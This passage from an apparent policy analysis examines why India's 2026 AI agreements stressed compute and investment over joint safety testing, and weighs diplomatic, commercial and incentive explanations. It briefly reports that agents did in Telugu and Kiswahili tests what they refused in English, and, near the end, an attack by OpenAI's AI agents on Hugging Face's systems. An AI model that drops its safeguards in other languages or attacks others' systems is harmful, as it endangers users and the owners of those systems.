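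The February 2026 summit in New Delhi had a similar emphasis. Its two commons were for sharing applications and safety tools, and one of its company pledges was about testing models in more languages. Four days after it ended, a MeitY official told the Standing Committee that the ministry was collecting recordings of the sessions and compiling a directory of exhibitors. The official promised that achieving "real outcomes" would be the ministry's highest priority, and mentioned a new tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. The published extract of this evidence includes no plan for joint evaluations, though four days was too short to expect a detailed one.

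But speaking for the Global South also gives India a reason to test models. Poorer countries use the same chatbots as rich ones and have less power to get faults corrected. In the Telugu and Kiswahili tests, agents did things they refused to do in English, the kind of unequal treatment Indian diplomats object to. Sahiba argued in 2024 that an Indian institute could connect developed and developing countries and promote safety measures suited to emerging economies. India did not join the testing network, although Kenya did.

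A preference for universal forums may have contributed. Singh told the Geneva meeting that the dialogue had to take place at the UN, where every country has a seat. The testing network has only ten members. But India belongs to the Quad and joined the American-led Pax Silica in the same month as its own summit, so it doesn't avoid small groups on principle. It evidently expected to gain more from those groups than from the testing network.

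India's diplomacy therefore explains the language of its agreements, especially the frequent use of "inclusive", better than it explains the absence of testing.

### Partners had chips and money to offer

Compute may also dominate the agreements because India's partners, particularly the United States, wanted to provide it. Rhodium Group describes the two countries' needs as complementary. India can build data centres but has too little domestic demand to fill them, while American companies need more capacity than they have at home and want to sell AI abroad before China does. India also has a large IT industry that installs AI systems for businesses around the world.

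No offer of joint testing could compete for ministers' attention with the sums that companies plan to invest in India. Business Standard reports that Google plans to invest $15 billion in a data centre hub in southern India and Microsoft $17.5 billion in expanding its own centres. OpenAI has booked 100 megawatts of capacity from Tata Consultancy Services, with an option on ten times as much. The bank Nomura counted $277 billion in investment plans announced at the February summit, to be spread over five to seven years. These are company plans, and much of the money may never arrive.

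India also can't easily get advanced processors any other way. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a government page, notes that GPUs are made mainly in one country. In August 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament that India's compute relied on GPUs from around the world, according to Financial Express. A team at IIT Madras can write a Tamil safety test without anyone's permission but can't make an advanced GPU such as Nvidia's H100, so it was reasonable for negotiators to focus on what India could not produce.

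The US government's turn away from trustworthy AI made a testing agreement between India and the United States even less likely. But the EU did offer to cooperate on testing, so a lack of foreign offers cannot explain why India's agreement with the EU had produced no visible results by the end of 2026.

The offers also depended on what India asked for, and it had plenty to bargain with. Mint's *The great compute buildout* reports that Indians make up about a tenth of ChatGPT's users worldwide. It also describes the tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that serve global customers from Indian data centres. India could have used this leverage to ask AI developers for early access to their models, but no such request is on the public record. Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to insist on "reliable frontier model access" from Washington, along with stable tariffs and a role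 in allied production. "Access" here most likely means a dependable supply of models for Indian businesses, rather than the permission testers would need to probe a model before its release.

Of the five explanations, this one best accounts for the agreements with the United States and its companies. It fits the European case badly.

### Signing brings more credit than delivery

Two leaders can announce an agreement at the end of a visit, but its results, if any, come years later, perhaps under different ministers, and few people check them. Officials therefore have more reason to sign agreements than to carry them out, and India's 2026 rules on visit documents made some agreements easier to sign.

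Judging by its targets, the IndiaAI Mission was under little pressure to deliver with foreign partners. For 2025–26 it had to provide GPUs, fund students, open laboratories and support start-ups, but the list given to the Standing Committee has no target for joint projects abroad. MeitY named "international collaboration" among the activities it was scaling up, but there are no details of this in the committee's published account of the Mission.

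India has reported its agreements on digital public infrastructure better than its cooperation on AI safety. By February 2026, it had signed agreements with 23 countries on these shared government systems for identity, payments and data exchange. *India has signed MoU / agreements with 23 countries*, from MeitY's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), says the agreements are mainly meant to help other countries copy or adopt Indian platforms, and refers to an annexed list of partners. Parliament received country lists and launch dates. Nobody has published anything similar for cooperation on AI safety.

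India's partnerships on identity and payment systems were better reported than those on AI safety, partly because India had a better product to offer. It had run these systems at home for years before offering them to others, so partners knew what they were getting. A launch is also easy to verify by checking whether a traveller can pay with UPI in a foreign shop. In AI safety, India had no working institute and no widely used test to offer, and a promise to "deepen cooperation" is harder to verify because it has no launch date.

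The contrast is limited because the total of 23 counts only signatures. It doesn't show how many of those countries run an Indian system or how many people use it, and some of the agreements may be as inactive as the weaker AI memoranda. India reported well on the start of each agreement and the launches that followed, which make good publicity.

Incentives help explain why so many AI agreements produced no record of results. Incentives alone don't explain why the agreements favoured compute over safety, because a minister can sign a testing agreement as quickly as a compute agreement. They may have had an indirect effect, because officials can count GPUs and trainees and announce a new total every few months, whereas a safety test may show that a model the government has praised gives dangerous advice.

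### The case for access before testing

Some Indian officials would object that the pattern needs no excuse, because a country must have AI before it can usefully test it. Singh took this position in Geneva. At home, the government's Press Information Bureau made a practical argument in a February 2026 explainer, saying that shared access to resources lets innovation move faster and reach more people, and that models trained on Indian data make the country more self-reliant. CSP-IISc (2026), a policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science, likewise puts compute first among the "pillars" of AI infrastructure.

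The argument is strong, because testers need processors and data too, and a student who has never run a large model will struggle to evaluate one. Delay can also do harm. If a village clinic has no doctor, an imperfect diagnostic tool may be better than none, and strict testing rules written for London hospitals could keep it out. A country that only tests foreign products will also remain dependent on the companies that make them.

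But many Indians already use chatbots without waiting for a government programme, and they need safe answers now to questions about medicines or debts. Testing also doesn't have to compete with access for compute. If the March figures were roughly right, the Mission had more than 25,000 idle GPUs, far more than a team would need to test an open model. It could have lent some to universities without taking any from start-ups.

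The argument for putting access first is strongest against expensive requirements, such as making every small company pay for an audit before it launches a product. It does not justify postponing a national testing team that would cost little and could use equipment India already has.

### India as a testing specialist

Others argue that India should specialise in evaluation. In March 2026, Business Standard reported the views of two co-founders of AISC, a Paris-based group that organises discussions on AI safety. One of them, Miailhe, compared the opportunity to India's success with generic drugs. India could not outspend the companies that discovered new medicines, but it became very good at making and testing them. He suggested that it could likewise become the place where the world checks frontier models. The other, Cyrus Hodes, said testing was still an unsolved scientific and engineering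 problem, of a kind that India had always been good at solving.

Hodes put the opportunity at $300 billion. He started from forecasts that AI will generate more than $1.5 trillion in economic output by 2030, so his figure assumes India could capture about a fifth of that from safety and security tools. The report gives no basis for such a large share. Both men lead an organisation that promotes AI safety, so their figure is better read as advocacy than as a forecast.

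The comparison with drugs has two further problems. First, regulators require evidence that a medicine works and is safe before a company can sell it, which guarantees demand for trials, whereas most AI developers can choose whether to pay for an outside test and can pick a tester who is easy to please. Second, generic manufacturers can obtain the medicine they want to copy, but an outside tester can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

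The broader idea, that India could test AI systems for foreign customers, is better than the number attached to it. Indian IT companies already install AI systems for banks and manufacturers abroad, and those customers will want to know how often an agent leaks data or ignores its instructions. These companies could expand into testing without India having to train a frontier model, and the country's many languages would give its testers an advantage over rivals who work mainly in English. Testing that customers pay for would also last longer than a government project.

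Sahiba proposed an approach in between, with India concentrating on how AI systems behave in particular sectors, such as health care, finance and logistics, and on harms linked to Indian society and languages. That suits India's current skills and would still give foreign institutes something to work on with India. It would cover dangerous capabilities only where they appeared in an application, so India would still need a separate team, or a foreign partner, to study how well a new model can hack.

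### A change of tone after the 2026 incidents

By October 2026, at least one senior official was putting more weight on risk. Ayush reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi on 7 October that there was a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. His two reasons were Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic had released only under tight restrictions, and the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Both concern dangerous capabilities or loss of control, which India's agreements had rarely mentioned.

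After the leaders of China and the United States agreed in September to hold talks on AI, he also objected to the two countries settling safety rules between themselves. He wanted India and other countries of the Global South to take part. He now applied the old theme of inclusion to safety rules as well as to processors and skills.

The change was partial. In the same speech, Shrivastava described innovation as one of the Mission's prime concerns because AI was changing from week to week. He is not reported to have offered new money for safety, and one official's speech is weak evidence of a new policy. The next national budget, due in February 2027, will be the first since the Hugging Face attack. A safety outlay well above Rs 20.46 crore would be much stronger evidence that priorities had changed.
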